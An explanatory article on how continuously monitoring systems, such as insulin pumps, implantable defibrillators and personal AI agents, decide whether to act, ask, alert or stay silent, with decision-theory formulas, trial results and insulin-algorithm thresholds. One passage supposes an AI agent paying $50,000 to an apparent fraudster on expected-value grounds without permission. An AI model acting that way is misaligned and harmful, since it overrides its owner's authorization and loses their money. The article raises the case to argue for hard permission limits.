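# When AI That Monitors a Person Continuously Should Act and When It Should Defer

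## Continuous monitoring and the four ways a system can respond

In continuous monitoring, a device or program automatically collects data about one person at short intervals over days or years. Examples include glucose sensors, smartwatches, hospital monitors, home motion sensors, and software assistants that read a person's messages and calendar. Some of these systems only record the data, while others use it to intervene. Designers of systems that intervene have to decide when the system should act on its own and when it should leave the decision to the person.

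Computer scientists call a system proactive if it intervenes before anyone asks it to. Lee's survey *Proactive Computing* (2026) distinguishes these systems from ones that only predict. Correctly forecasting that a user will soon be cold, late or ill doesn't determine whether a program should act on the forecast. This question affects many people, since manufacturers shipped 611.5 million wearable devices in 2025, according to an industry estimate that Lee cites.

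Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, is asleep wearing a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. At 3:00 a.m. the sensor reads 100 mg/dL, which is normal, but glucose has been falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. At that rate it will pass 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, at 3:30. At 3:46 it will pass 54, the level at which the brain begins to run short of fuel and the person needs immediate treatment. The pump can cut the flow of insulin, sound an alert, ask permission to cut the flow, or continue unchanged until the next reading in five minutes.

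Any monitoring system can respond in four ways. It stays silent when it changes nothing and sends no message. It alerts when it sends a message meant to draw someone's attention and leaves any action to that person. Many devices and papers call this an alarm. It asks when it proposes one particular action and waits for the person's permission. Its request is called an approval prompt. It acts when it changes something, such as a dose, a valve or the contents of an outbox, without seeking permission at that moment. Permission to act usually comes earlier, as a standing rule, which is a permission or ban that the person sets in advance for a whole class of actions.

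If the system stays silent at 3:00 a.m., the pump keeps delivering insulin at the current rate. A system that asks needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. If no answer means no, prompting a sleeping wearer only makes a noise. If the system instead takes no answer as a yes after a few minutes, it is acting with a delay.

Real devices often combine responses. According to *Advancements in Insulin Pumps*, a 2024 review, early pumps with a linked sensor first sounded a low-glucose warning, then shut off the insulin if the wearer did not react. Templer (2022), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, describes a pump Medtronic released in 2009 that suspended insulin at a preset threshold without the wearer's confirmation and also sounded an alert.

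### How a stream of data differs from a request

A monitoring system has to choose one of the four responses every time new data arrive. It can't assume that the person has noticed a need, has one at all, or will see the response. A search engine can assume these things because someone has just typed a question and is waiting for the answer.

A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, or about 105,000 a year. A watch that checked the heartbeat every ten seconds would make 8,640 checks a day. The right response to nearly all of them is silence. A rule that misjudges one glucose reading in a hundred will be wrong almost three times a day, so an error rate that would be tolerable in a tool used occasionally can be a nuisance or a danger in one that runs continuously.

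A system's past responses also affect the data it later receives. If the pump gives extra insulin at 2:00 a.m., that insulin is still lowering glucose at 5:00, so the 5:00 reading reflects both the earlier dose and the body's own state. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's output feeds back into its input. A poor search engine result does not change the user's next question in this direct, physical way.

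What is normal for the person being monitored also changes over time. Resting heart rate drifts down as someone gets fitter and jumps with a fever. The insulin needs of a person with type 1 diabetes vary considerably from day to day (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024, *Closed-loop systems*), and they rise in later pregnancy. A setting that a doctor chose in spring may be wrong by autumn, and clinic visits are too far apart to catch every change.

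### Glucose, insulin and the pump

Glucose is the sugar that blood carries to the body's cells as fuel, and insulin is the hormone that lets many of those cells take it up. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin for life. The dose has to match what they eat, how much they move, and things that nobody measures, such as stress or an infection that has not yet caused symptoms.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes. Its fine filament sits just under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so the readings trail blood glucose by some minutes. An insulin pump delivers insulin under the skin through a thin tube or short needle. It supplies basal insulin, a steady background flow that covers the body's needs overnight and between meals, and boluses, which are single larger doses for a meal or a high reading. Pumps can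 adjust the basal flow by as little as 0.01 units per hour, according to *The Impact of Insulin Pump Therapy on Glycemic Regulation in Children* (2026).

Clinicians usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L), and call the share of the day a person spends there "time in range." The dangers above and below that range are very different. Too much insulin lowers glucose, which the brain needs from minute to minute. The person may shake and sweat, then become confused, and in a severe case have a seizure, fall into a coma or die, all within hours. Some people who have had diabetes for many years no longer feel the early symptoms, and others may sleep through them.

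Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which over years damages the nerves and the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. But if insulin stops altogether, the body breaks down fat for fuel and acids build up in the blood. This condition, called diabetic ketoacidosis, can begin within hours and can kill without treatment. Pump wearers are at risk because pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so when the flow stops there is no slow-acting reserve under the skin. Cutting off insulin at night is therefore a mild measure if it lasts half an hour, but may not be if it lasts until morning.

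Even fast-acting insulin is slow compared with the events it has to control. According to Templer, it begins to work 10 to 15 minutes after it goes under the skin, has its greatest effect at 40 to 60 minutes and may keep working for four to six hours. In the 3:00 a.m. case, cutting the flow at 3:00 does not affect the insulin delivered at 2:00 and 2:30, which is still working, and most of the benefit comes after 3:30.

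Automated insulin delivery (AID) connects a CGM to a pump through an algorithm that changes the dose without being told to. In the early 1960s, Arnold Kadish built a bedside machine with one pump for insulin and another for glucose or glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. Both pumps stayed off while blood glucose was within a set range, so even this early design included silence as a response. Current systems are worn on the body and revise the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, using methods that range from simple feedback to forecasting the wearer's glucose.

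The commercial systems that Kadiyala and colleagues reviewed are all hybrid closed loops, which adjust basal insulin themselves but still need the wearer to announce upcoming meals to the pump, usually with an estimate of the carbohydrate. This is necessary because food raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, and only the wearer knows about a meal before it starts.

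The American Diabetes Association's 2025 *Standards of Care* were the first edition to name AID the preferred way to deliver insulin in type 1 diabetes (*A Qualitative Analysis of Provider-Level Barriers to Prescribing Diabetes Technology*, 2025). For 2026, the association removed certain treatment requirements that patients had to meet before starting on it. But fewer than 30 percent of people with type 1 diabetes use the recommended delivery technology, according to *Standards of Care to Practice* (Leonard, Kamboj and Ebekozien, 2026).

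### Levels of automation

Engineers began to classify such divisions of labour long before wearable devices existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely operated underwater vehicles, whose operators on the surface could not steer every movement of a mechanical arm by hand. It described supervisory control, in which a machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. A person sleeping while an AID system runs also has this supervisory role, but is not monitoring the system.

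Their best-known contribution is a scale of ten levels. At level one the person does everything. At level two the computer lists the options, at three it narrows them, and at four it recommends one. At level five it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at six it gives the person a limited time to stop it. From level seven upward the computer goes ahead alone. It always reports afterwards at level seven, only on request at eight, and only when its program calls for it at nine. At level ten the person has no part at all.

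Approval prompts are level five. The older pump that warned first and then shut off the insulin is level six, and the 2009 pump that suspended insulin and alerted at the same time is level seven. Staying silent has no level, because a level describes a lasting arrangement and silence is a response to a single reading. For example, a level seven pump may stay silent for most of a night.

A single number can't describe a device that automates some functions more than others, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. According to the summary in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, the designer chooses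 the degree for each function by first considering the effects on the human operator, including mental workload, loss of skill and reduced awareness of the situation. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be.

Four familiar systems come out quite differently on this scheme.

| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Carrying out |
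|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump (hybrid closed loop) | Automatic for glucose; the wearer reports meals | Automatic | Automatic for basal insulin; the wearer decides on meal doses | Automatic |
| Smartwatch notification of an irregular heartbeat | Automatic | Automatic | The watch picks when to notify; the wearer picks what to do | The wearer |
| Thermostat | Automatic for temperature | Automatic: a comparison with a set number | Automatic, under the occupant's standing rule | Automatic |
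| Personal AI agent | Automatic, within the accounts the person has connected | Automatic | Depends on the task | Depends on the permissions the person has given |

A personal AI agent here means a program, built on a language model, that can read a person's messages and files and act through their accounts. It is the hardest of the four systems to classify because the same agent may sort mail without supervision, draft a reply for the person to edit, and need the person's approval before paying a bill.

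The thermostat scores about as high as the pump, though few people worry about it. The scheme rates systems by who does the work, and designers consider the size of the possible harm only when they evaluate the result. The scheme also leaves out limits on what a system may do. An agent that may spend $20 without approval and one that may spend $5,000 are at the same level for choosing and carrying out actions, but the second agent's owner has given it control of far more money.

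### What the choice turns on

The right response at 3:00 a.m. depends first on how much time there is. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the wearer has half an hour before the reading is low, which is long enough for a cut in insulin to help somewhat. At 3 mg/dL a minute, the reading would be low in ten minutes and under 54 in about fifteen, before the cut could have much effect. Only sugar works that fast, and the wearer has to be awake to eat it, so the pump needs to sound an alert as well as cut insulin. An irregular heartbeat in a person with no symptoms can generally wait until morning, and a cool living room can wait even longer.

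Some of a device's actions are easier to reverse than others. A pump that has cut the basal flow can restore it at the next reading, but it cannot take back a bolus, which keeps working for hours. Similarly, an AI agent can delete a draft but cannot reliably recall a sent message. Alerts also have an irreversible effect, though a smaller one, when they interrupt sleep.

Confidence covers the sensor reading, the forecast and the choice of remedy. A wearer who rolls onto a CGM can squeeze fluid away from the filament and cause a low reading while blood glucose is normal. Even when the reading is right, the forecast may be wrong, because a fall of 1 mg/dL a minute often levels off by itself. The right remedy may also be uncertain, since a watch may detect an irregular rhythm quite well but have no basis for recommending a drug. The formula for choosing among the four responses weighs this confidence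 against the harm each possible mistake would cause.

Some facts can come only from the person. The wearer may have drunk a glass of juice at 2:55, which the sensor will not show for several minutes, or may be planning a long run at six. An agent that drafts an apology to a colleague may have no record of the phone call that settled the quarrel. When such facts could change the right response, asking helps in a way that better sensors would not, as long as the person is awake, has time to answer and knows the answer. People can also provide some of these facts in advance. Most of the pumps that Kadiyala and colleagues compared have an activity setting, and a wearer who switches it on before exercise gives the algorithm a fact it would otherwise have to infer from falling glucose.

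## The decision rule: act, ask, alert or stay silent

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, ranks options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this method to software that offers unrequested help. He argued that a program should act by itself only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting, after accounting for the disruption to someone who wanted no help.

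His test case was LookOut, which worked alongside the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting in response. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

### The threshold for acting

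There are four possible outcomes, since the system either acts or doesn't, and the person either needs the action or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, but only two differences affect the choice. Let B be the benefit of acting rather than staying silent when the person needs the action, and H the harm of acting when the person does not need it. If p is the probability of need, acting is worth this much more than silence:

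pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive, so that acting beats silence, when

p > H / (B + H)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should act when the probability that action is needed exceeds 50 percent. That threshold rises to 75 percent if the harm is three times the benefit and falls to 10 percent if the benefit is nine times the harm.

In Horvitz's version, p is the probability that the user has a particular goal. For a monitoring system, p is the probability that the person needs the action. This can be much lower than the probability that the sensor has detected something real, because a real fall in glucose may level off by itself.

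The threshold depends on circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that a missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. A system can also take a smaller action. When LookOut could not find a day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an insulin pump can halve the background flow instead of stopping it. If this reduces the harm of a mistake by more than it reduces the benefit, the smaller cut can be justified at a lower p.

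### When a question is worth the interruption

Horvitz then adds asking as a third option. An unwanted question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than just acting. As the probability that the person wants the action rises, the best choice therefore tends to shift from silence to asking to acting.

A simple version of this needs three more quantities. The question costs c in attention, whether or not the person needs anything. The person replies, correctly, with probability r. The delay while the system waits for the reply reduces the benefit by d. If no reply comes, the system does nothing. A reply of "no" leaves the person where silence would have, so the system gains something only when the person both needs the action and replies. Compared with silence, asking is worth

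r·p·(B − d) − c

Suppose that B = 10, H = 30, c = 1 and d = 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Acting is worth 40p − 30, so it is better than silence when p is above 0.75. If the person is awake and replies nine times in ten, asking is worth 8.1p − 1. The system should then stay silent when p is below 0.12, ask when p is between 0.12 and 0.91, and act when p is above 0.91.

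If the person is asleep and replies only one time in five, asking is worth 1.8p − 1. The system should then ask only when p is between 0.56 and 0.76, and act when p is higher.

| Probability of need (p) | Value of acting | Value of asking, awake | Value of asking, asleep | Best response, awake | Best response, asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −28 | −0.6 | −0.9 | Stay silent | Stay silent |
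| 0.30 | −18 | 1.4 | −0.5 | Ask | Stay silent |
| 0.65 | −4 | 4.3 | 0.2 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.85 | 4 | 5.9 | 0.5 | Ask | Act |
| 0.95 | 8 | 6.7 | 0.7 | Act | Act |

At p = 0.85, the system should ask a person who is awake but act for one who is asleep, even though the evidence and the harm from a wrong action are the same in both cases. Acting is the right choice only if it is better than the next best option, and asking is a weak option when the person probably won't hear the question. The system can therefore act at a lower probability when the person cannot answer.

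In this example, the threshold for acting never falls below p = 0.75, because acting must also be better than staying silent. It reaches that level when r drops to about 0.15, below which asking is never the best option. Sleep also raises the value of p below which the system should do nothing, from 0.12 to 0.56. The example favors asking by assigning the same attention cost to waking someone as to interrupting them at lunch. If the attention cost of waking them is 2 instead of 1, asking is never the best option while they sleep.

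The same formula works for alerts with two changes. The reply rate r becomes the chance that the person notices the alert and does the right thing, and B becomes the benefit of what the person can do, which may be greater than the benefit of anything the device can do. When glucose is falling fast, only sugar can correct it in time, so an alert can be worth sending even if the wearer may sleep through it.

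Some systems announce an action and carry it out unless the person objects, which is level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The system then takes a wrong action only if the person fails to reply, so the value of this option is p(B − d) − (1 − r)(1 − p)H − c. For the person who is awake, it is better than either asking or acting immediately when p is between about 0.77 and 0.93. For the sleeper, it is never the best option, because a sleeping person rarely objects in time and the delay reduces the benefit.

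### Waiting, when the system cannot ask

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) tracks the heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms. In the worst of these, ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the person loses consciousness within seconds. The device first tries a painless burst of rapid pacing and gives a shock if that fails. It can't ask the patient anything, but it can wait to see whether the rhythm continues.

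If waiting settled the matter completely, it would be like asking a question that always gets an answer and takes no attention. Its value would be p(B − d), or 9p with the numbers above, and acting at once would be better only when p exceeded 0.97. Real waits leave some doubt, and d grows quickly when the heart is not pumping. Still, a system that stays silent now can act on the next reading, so the value of silence has to include the value of that later choice. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this the option value of waiting in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey with a formal framework for such decisions.

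Arthur Moss and colleagues tested longer waits in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients with new ICDs to one of three programs. All the patients were at risk of sudden cardiac arrest and had the device as a precaution. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) lists the delay before treatment in each program:

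| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 and above | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The delayed program follows the logic of the formula. At higher heart rates, the rhythm is more likely to be dangerous and a delay does more harm, so the wait is shorter.

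An independent panel judged whether each treatment had been appropriate. Patients on the high-rate program had their first inappropriate treatment at about a fifth of the conventional rate (hazard ratio 0.21), and patients on the delayed program at about a quarter (0.24). Inappropriate shocks fell from 31 under conventional programming to 14 under the high-rate program and 15 under the delayed program. The death rate in the high-rate group was 45 percent of the conventional rate (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 85 percent). In the delayed group it was 56 percent (30 to 102 percent), but chance could explain that difference because the interval includes 100 percent.

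The risk of waiting was that patients would faint before treatment. Fainting was somewhat more common in the high-rate group (hazard ratio 1.32), though the difference could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval reached 2.47, so a doubling of the risk remains possible.

Treatments that the panel judged appropriate also fell. Appropriate pacing dropped from 111 under conventional programming to 38 in the high-rate group and 20 in the delayed group, while the number of appropriate shocks did not change significantly. The most likely explanation is that many of the rhythms that conventional devices correctly identified would have stopped by themselves and so did not need treatment. In an editorial quoted in Stuart's news report, *AHA*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised physicians to wait until detection was certain before treating, though he accepted that devices would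 then miss some important arrhythmias.

The harm from a wrong treatment is less clear than the trial's death rates suggest. Older studies linked inappropriate shocks to a 1.5- to twofold increase in mortality. But according to the review *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a later pooled analysis of five trials, including MADIT-RIT, found a higher risk of death only after a first appropriate shock. Sicker hearts may need more shocks and also fail sooner, which could explain the link. The trial's evidence for restraint doesn't depend on settling this question, because it comes from a randomised comparison, but estimating H for an ICD does.

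A second trial, ADVANCE III, supports longer waits. Some devices confirmed an arrhythmia after 18 fast beats out of 24, and others after 30 out of 40. Patients whose devices waited for 30 fast beats had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*.

Guidelines on ICD programming changed in 2015, and rates of inappropriate shocks from conventional devices have since been low. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, followed 2,998 patients who received an ICD at a Copenhagen hospital between 2010 and 2020. Over a median of 4.3 years, 2.7 percent had an inappropriate shock, or roughly one patient in 200 each year. Among patients with implants from 2010 to 2015, one inappropriate shock occurred for every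 36 patients over about four years, compared with one for every 86 among later patients. Appropriate shocks also became rarer, heart failure drugs improved over the same years, and the registry did not record how doctors had programmed the devices, so the decline can't be attributed to programming alone.

Other patients and devices have done less well. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year population study, 22 percent of patients had inappropriate shocks, though the rate fell sharply after doctors introduced higher thresholds and longer detection times in 2013 and 2014. Newer ICDs that keep their wires outside the heart and blood vessels gave inappropriate shocks to 7.1 percent of patients within a year, according to *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*. In the device's earlier trial, the leading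 cause was counting small signals from the heart's upper chambers as extra beats. Waiting helps less with that kind of error, because a sensor that misreads every beat will still be misreading them after 12 seconds.

### Interruption budgets for AI agents

Software agents can ask questions and choose when to interrupt. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites a two-month test in which an assistant learned from feedback how long to delay its code suggestions, and developers' acceptance rate rose from 4.9 to 18.6 percent. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, restate Horvitz's rule as a formula in which the agent notifies, asks, drafts or stays silent, whichever has the highest expected usefulness minus the disruption from interrupting. They also compared the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and found none that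 clearly described calculating this disruption or treating silence as a deliberate choice.

A simpler control is to cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such interruption budgets on eight language models handling customer service in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played a customer who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The researchers counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. To check this measure, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. They judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75 percent of the time, excluding ties.

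Without a cap, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 73, 52 and 36 percent, respectively, and preserved 49, 71 and 80 percent of the score gain that unlimited questions gave over asking none. The agents' total scores stayed at 86 to 94 percent of the unlimited level, partly because agents that could ask nothing already earned much of the score.

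Questions beyond the third added about half as much per unit of attention as the average question. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a question budget benefits users who would give up more than about two points out of 100 to save one unit of attention, and leaves other users worse off. The right budget also depends on the agent. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At the researchers' illustrative value of attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one.

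Budgets helped much less on research tasks, where the simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues and revealed one per question. Caps of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 15.6 percent but lowered the score by 3.1 points, which was not an overall improvement at the same illustrative value. All these results come from simulated users who had started the conversation themselves. A person may well find an agent's unexpected question during dinner more burdensome.

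A budget and the penalty c are two ways to limit how often the system asks. If a person will tolerate three questions a day, a designer can raise c until the system expects to ask about three. Tang and colleagues call this increase a shadow price. It leads the system to save its questions for when they matter most, while a plain cap may run out by noon. But this only works if the system can estimate the value of each question.

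### Whose values, and how accurate a probability

The formula requires known values for B, H and c, but these vary from person to person. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

People may also want to limit what an assistant can do, which a single threshold doesn't allow. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that followed a user's screen, speech and clicks during data exploration and chose whether to stay silent, ask or help directly. In a study with 16 people, some left all its sensing on but restricted it to asking or to silence. Showing participants why the assistant had stayed silent helped them see the silence as a choice and gave them a reason they could disagree with. In an earlier round, a researcher secretly played the assistant for 14 people, who took up only 38 of its 70 unrequested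 contributions. Many of the other 32 offered a useful kind of help at the wrong moment. These were single sessions on one task, so they show that preferences differ but not how people would set such controls over months.

One person's values also change with what else is going on. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes a personal agent that picks up a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. Each might pass its own threshold, but the agent still has to rank them. In Ferreira's example, it delivers the work warning first, holds the health alert until a pause, and summarizes the messages later. If the messages reported that a child was on the way to hospital, the order would change. In the formula, c for any one notification includes the attention it takes away from the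 others.

The probability p can also be wrong. A system is well calibrated if the events to which it assigns 90 percent happen about 90 percent of the time. Suppose a system reports p = 0.95 in cases where the true figure is 0.70. With the earlier values, it acts and loses 2 on average, while asking a person who is awake would have gained 4.7. When H is larger than B, overconfidence at high probabilities is a serious mistake. Systems that look for rare events can easily make it, because even an accurate detector of something rare can produce mostly false alerts.

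Feedback doesn't reliably correct this. Tang and colleagues note that a system gets a rejection after a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it often gets no evidence of whether the person needed help. A system that learns only from accepted and rejected suggestions may come to favour moments when people readily accept, and overlook people it never approaches.

Zhang and colleagues directly tested a rule much like Horvitz's, in which agents asked a question only if the information it was estimated to bring exceeded a threshold for the burden of asking. The rule did not reduce the burden on attention at all. In a follow-up with three GPT models under the same hard cap on questions, it picked questions that a separate model judged less valuable than the ones the agents chose without it, and it earned 4.6 fewer points for an equal burden. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the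 burden by only 16 percent. The cap was the only method that reliably controlled how often they asked, and it doesn't depend on the agents' estimates being right.

A system that compares p with one fixed threshold can choose badly even when p is well calibrated. For example, an agent may be 90 percent sure that its owner wants to reply to an invitation but have written a bad reply. Tang and colleagues show that a fixed threshold on need is guaranteed to be optimal only if the value of stepping in rises steadily with p while the quality and risk of the action stay the same. This is roughly true for an insulin pump that makes the same small adjustment every few minutes, but not for a general-purpose agent, whose next action might be a calendar entry or a bank transfer.

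### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

Suppose an agent has access to its owner's bank account, and someone emails to say that the seller will cancel a house purchase unless 50,000 dollars arrives within the hour. If the agent values the house at 450,000 dollars and the money lost to a fraudster at 50,000, it will pay whenever it thinks the email is more than 10 percent likely to be genuine. A designer could raise that threshold to 30 percent by adding a 100,000 dollar penalty for paying without permission. But a fraudulent sender can lower it again by claiming a bigger loss, and a large enough loss will outweigh any fixed penalty.

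Tang and colleagues therefore treat authorization as a hard limit. Their system first removes every action it lacks permission for, then compares the expected values of the rest. Permission comes from a record that changes only when the owner verifiably grants, alters or withdraws it. The system may not infer permission from the owner's past approval of similar payments. Interruptions, by contrast, carry a penalty or use up a limited allowance, because a good enough reason can justify one. The agent in the example may not pay, but it can still ask its owner for permission.

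Their second hard limit forbids any action whose probability of causing a loss above a certain size exceeds a ceiling, whatever the action's average value. This matters because a good average can hide a serious risk. Suppose a device takes a small automatic action 10,000 times a year. Each action has an average benefit of 1 to the wearer and a one in 100,000 chance of killing them, which the designer counts as a loss of 50,000. Each action's expected value is +0.5, so a rule based only on expected value would allow all of them, but together they give the wearer almost a 10 percent chance of dying within the year.

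A limit on the size of the action protects the wearer even if nobody knows the exact risk. A defender of expected value can reply that the limit is unnecessary because the designer set the value of a life too low, and the rule would refuse the action at any value above 100,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule still requires a good estimate of a very small probability. One wearer's data could never show whether the risk is one in 100,000 or one in 40,000, and at one in 40,000 each action is a net loss even at the original value.

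The ceiling applies to each action separately, and a ceiling of one in 100,000 would allow everything in this example. A designer therefore has to set it with the yearly number of actions in mind, or also limit how much the system may do in a given period.

Hard limits also block some good actions. If an agent has no permission to call an ambulance and its owner is unconscious, its only option under the framework is to ask someone who cannot reply. The person therefore has to give standing permission for emergencies beforehand. ICD patients do this when they agree to the implant, because they will not be able to consent to a shock when they need one.

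## How an insulin pump adjusts doses on its own

A hybrid closed loop system changes insulin doses without anyone approving each change. Its designers weigh most of the benefits and harms beforehand, when they choose the glucose thresholds and dose limits that the algorithm applies to each new reading. The pump manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care publishes the thresholds and limits of its Control-IQ algorithm, so a reader can follow step by step how it sets doses.

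### One five-minute cycle

A wearer who uses 34 units of insulin a day might have a preset basal rate of 0.7 units an hour. The pump also stores a correction factor, which is how far one unit lowers that person's glucose. The usual starting point is 1,700 divided by the total daily insulin dose, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor Optimizer*. For this wearer, the result is 50 mg/dL per unit.

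When the sensor sends a reading, the pump first adds up the insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act, called insulin on board. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and the wearer took a 2-unit bolus two hours ago. If a dose wears off evenly over five hours, 1.2 units are still active and will lower glucose by another 60 mg/dL. A pump that ignored them would treat the same high twice, an error called stacking.

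Over a fixed five hours, Control-IQ counts all boluses, adds any basal insulin above the preset rate and subtracts any shortfall below it, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement of the European Association for the Study of Diabetes. Control-IQ leaves out the preset basal insulin because it mainly offsets the glucose that the liver keeps releasing.

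Next the algorithm forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead from the sensor readings and the record of insulin delivered. It compares the forecast with its thresholds, calculates a dose, reduces it if it exceeds any limit, and sends the command to the pump. The cycle repeats every five minutes.

At the preset rate, one cycle delivers about 0.06 units, enough to lower this wearer's glucose by 3 mg/dL. A single wrong basal dose therefore does little harm, and the algorithm can correct it after the next reading. Errors become dangerous when they persist for many cycles or when the dose is a bolus. If sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, Control-IQ returns to the preset rate until they resume, according to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*.

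### Three types of controller

Engineers have used three main methods to turn readings into doses. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is common in industrial machinery, needs no model of the body. If G is the current glucose and T the target, the controller changes the basal rate by

a(G − T) + b × (sum of past values of G − T) + c × (rate of change of G)

The constants a, b and c set how strongly the controller reacts to each part. With invented values of 0.01 for a and 0.3 for c, a reading 40 mg/dL above target and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute adds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 units an hour, which doubles the example wearer's basal flow. If glucose were falling at the same speed, the controller would add only 0.1 units an hour. The sum of past errors raises the dose slowly when glucose stays high for hours, as it may during an illness.

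Plain PID control does not account for insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet absorbed. Medtronic's 670G and 780G pumps use a version with "insulin feedback" to correct for this, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021).

Model predictive control (MPC) uses equations that describe how a person's glucose responds to insulin and food. The controller tries out different series of future doses in the model and picks the one with the lowest cost, which in a simple form is

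sum of (forecast − T)² + w × sum of (change in dose)²

The first part penalises forecasts that miss the target, and the second, weighted by w, discourages abrupt changes. The pump delivers only the first dose in the series, then repeats the calculation with the next reading. The CamAPS FX app, which Hovorka's group at Cambridge developed, works this way and adapts its model to the wearer's daily patterns.

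With a target of 110, the simple cost function penalises forecasts of 70 and 150 equally, though 70 is on the edge of a dangerous low and 150 is harmless for an hour or two. Designers therefore have to penalise lows more heavily, or forbid any dose that would take the forecast below a set minimum.

According to Templer, fuzzy logic, which is less common, imitates the rules of thumb of experienced clinicians. One rule might be "if glucose is high and steady, add 0.5 units an hour," and another "if glucose is normal and steady, add nothing." If the controller rates a steady reading of 170 as 60 percent high and 40 percent normal, it adds 60 percent of the 0.5 units, or 0.3 units an hour, so the dose does not jump when glucose crosses a boundary.

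### Control-IQ's thresholds and limits

Control-IQ forecasts glucose with a model, as MPC does, but aims for a range instead of a single number. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) lists what the system does at each forecast glucose level. The wearer cannot change these levels, but can switch to a sleep or exercise mode with its own set.

| Response | Normal: forecast (mg/dL) | Sleep: forecast (mg/dL) | Exercise: forecast (mg/dL) |
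|---|---|---|---|
| Stop basal insulin | 70 or below | 70 or below | 80 or below |
| Reduce it | 70 to 112.5 | 70 to 112.5 | 80 to 140 |
| Keep the preset rate | 112.5 to 160 | 112.5 to 120 | 140 to 160 |
| Raise it | 160 or above | 120 or above | 160 or above |
| Also give an automatic bolus | 180 or above | Never | 180 or above |

The raised basal rate has a ceiling, which the algorithm calculates from the wearer's correction factor, recent daily insulin and insulin on board. The automatic bolus has stricter limits. It aims for 110 mg/dL, and Tandem Diabetes Care's quick-reference card adds that the pump delivers only 60 percent of the calculated dose. A leaflet from Cambridge University Hospitals explains that the calculation also takes insulin on board into account. As a formula, the dose is roughly

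0.6 × [(forecast − 110) / correction factor − insulin on board]

The pump can give at most one automatic bolus an hour, and none within an hour of any other bolus, including one the wearer gave or cancelled. No automatic bolus can exceed 6 units. According to the user guide, the 60 percent share and the hourly interval are meant to prevent stacking.

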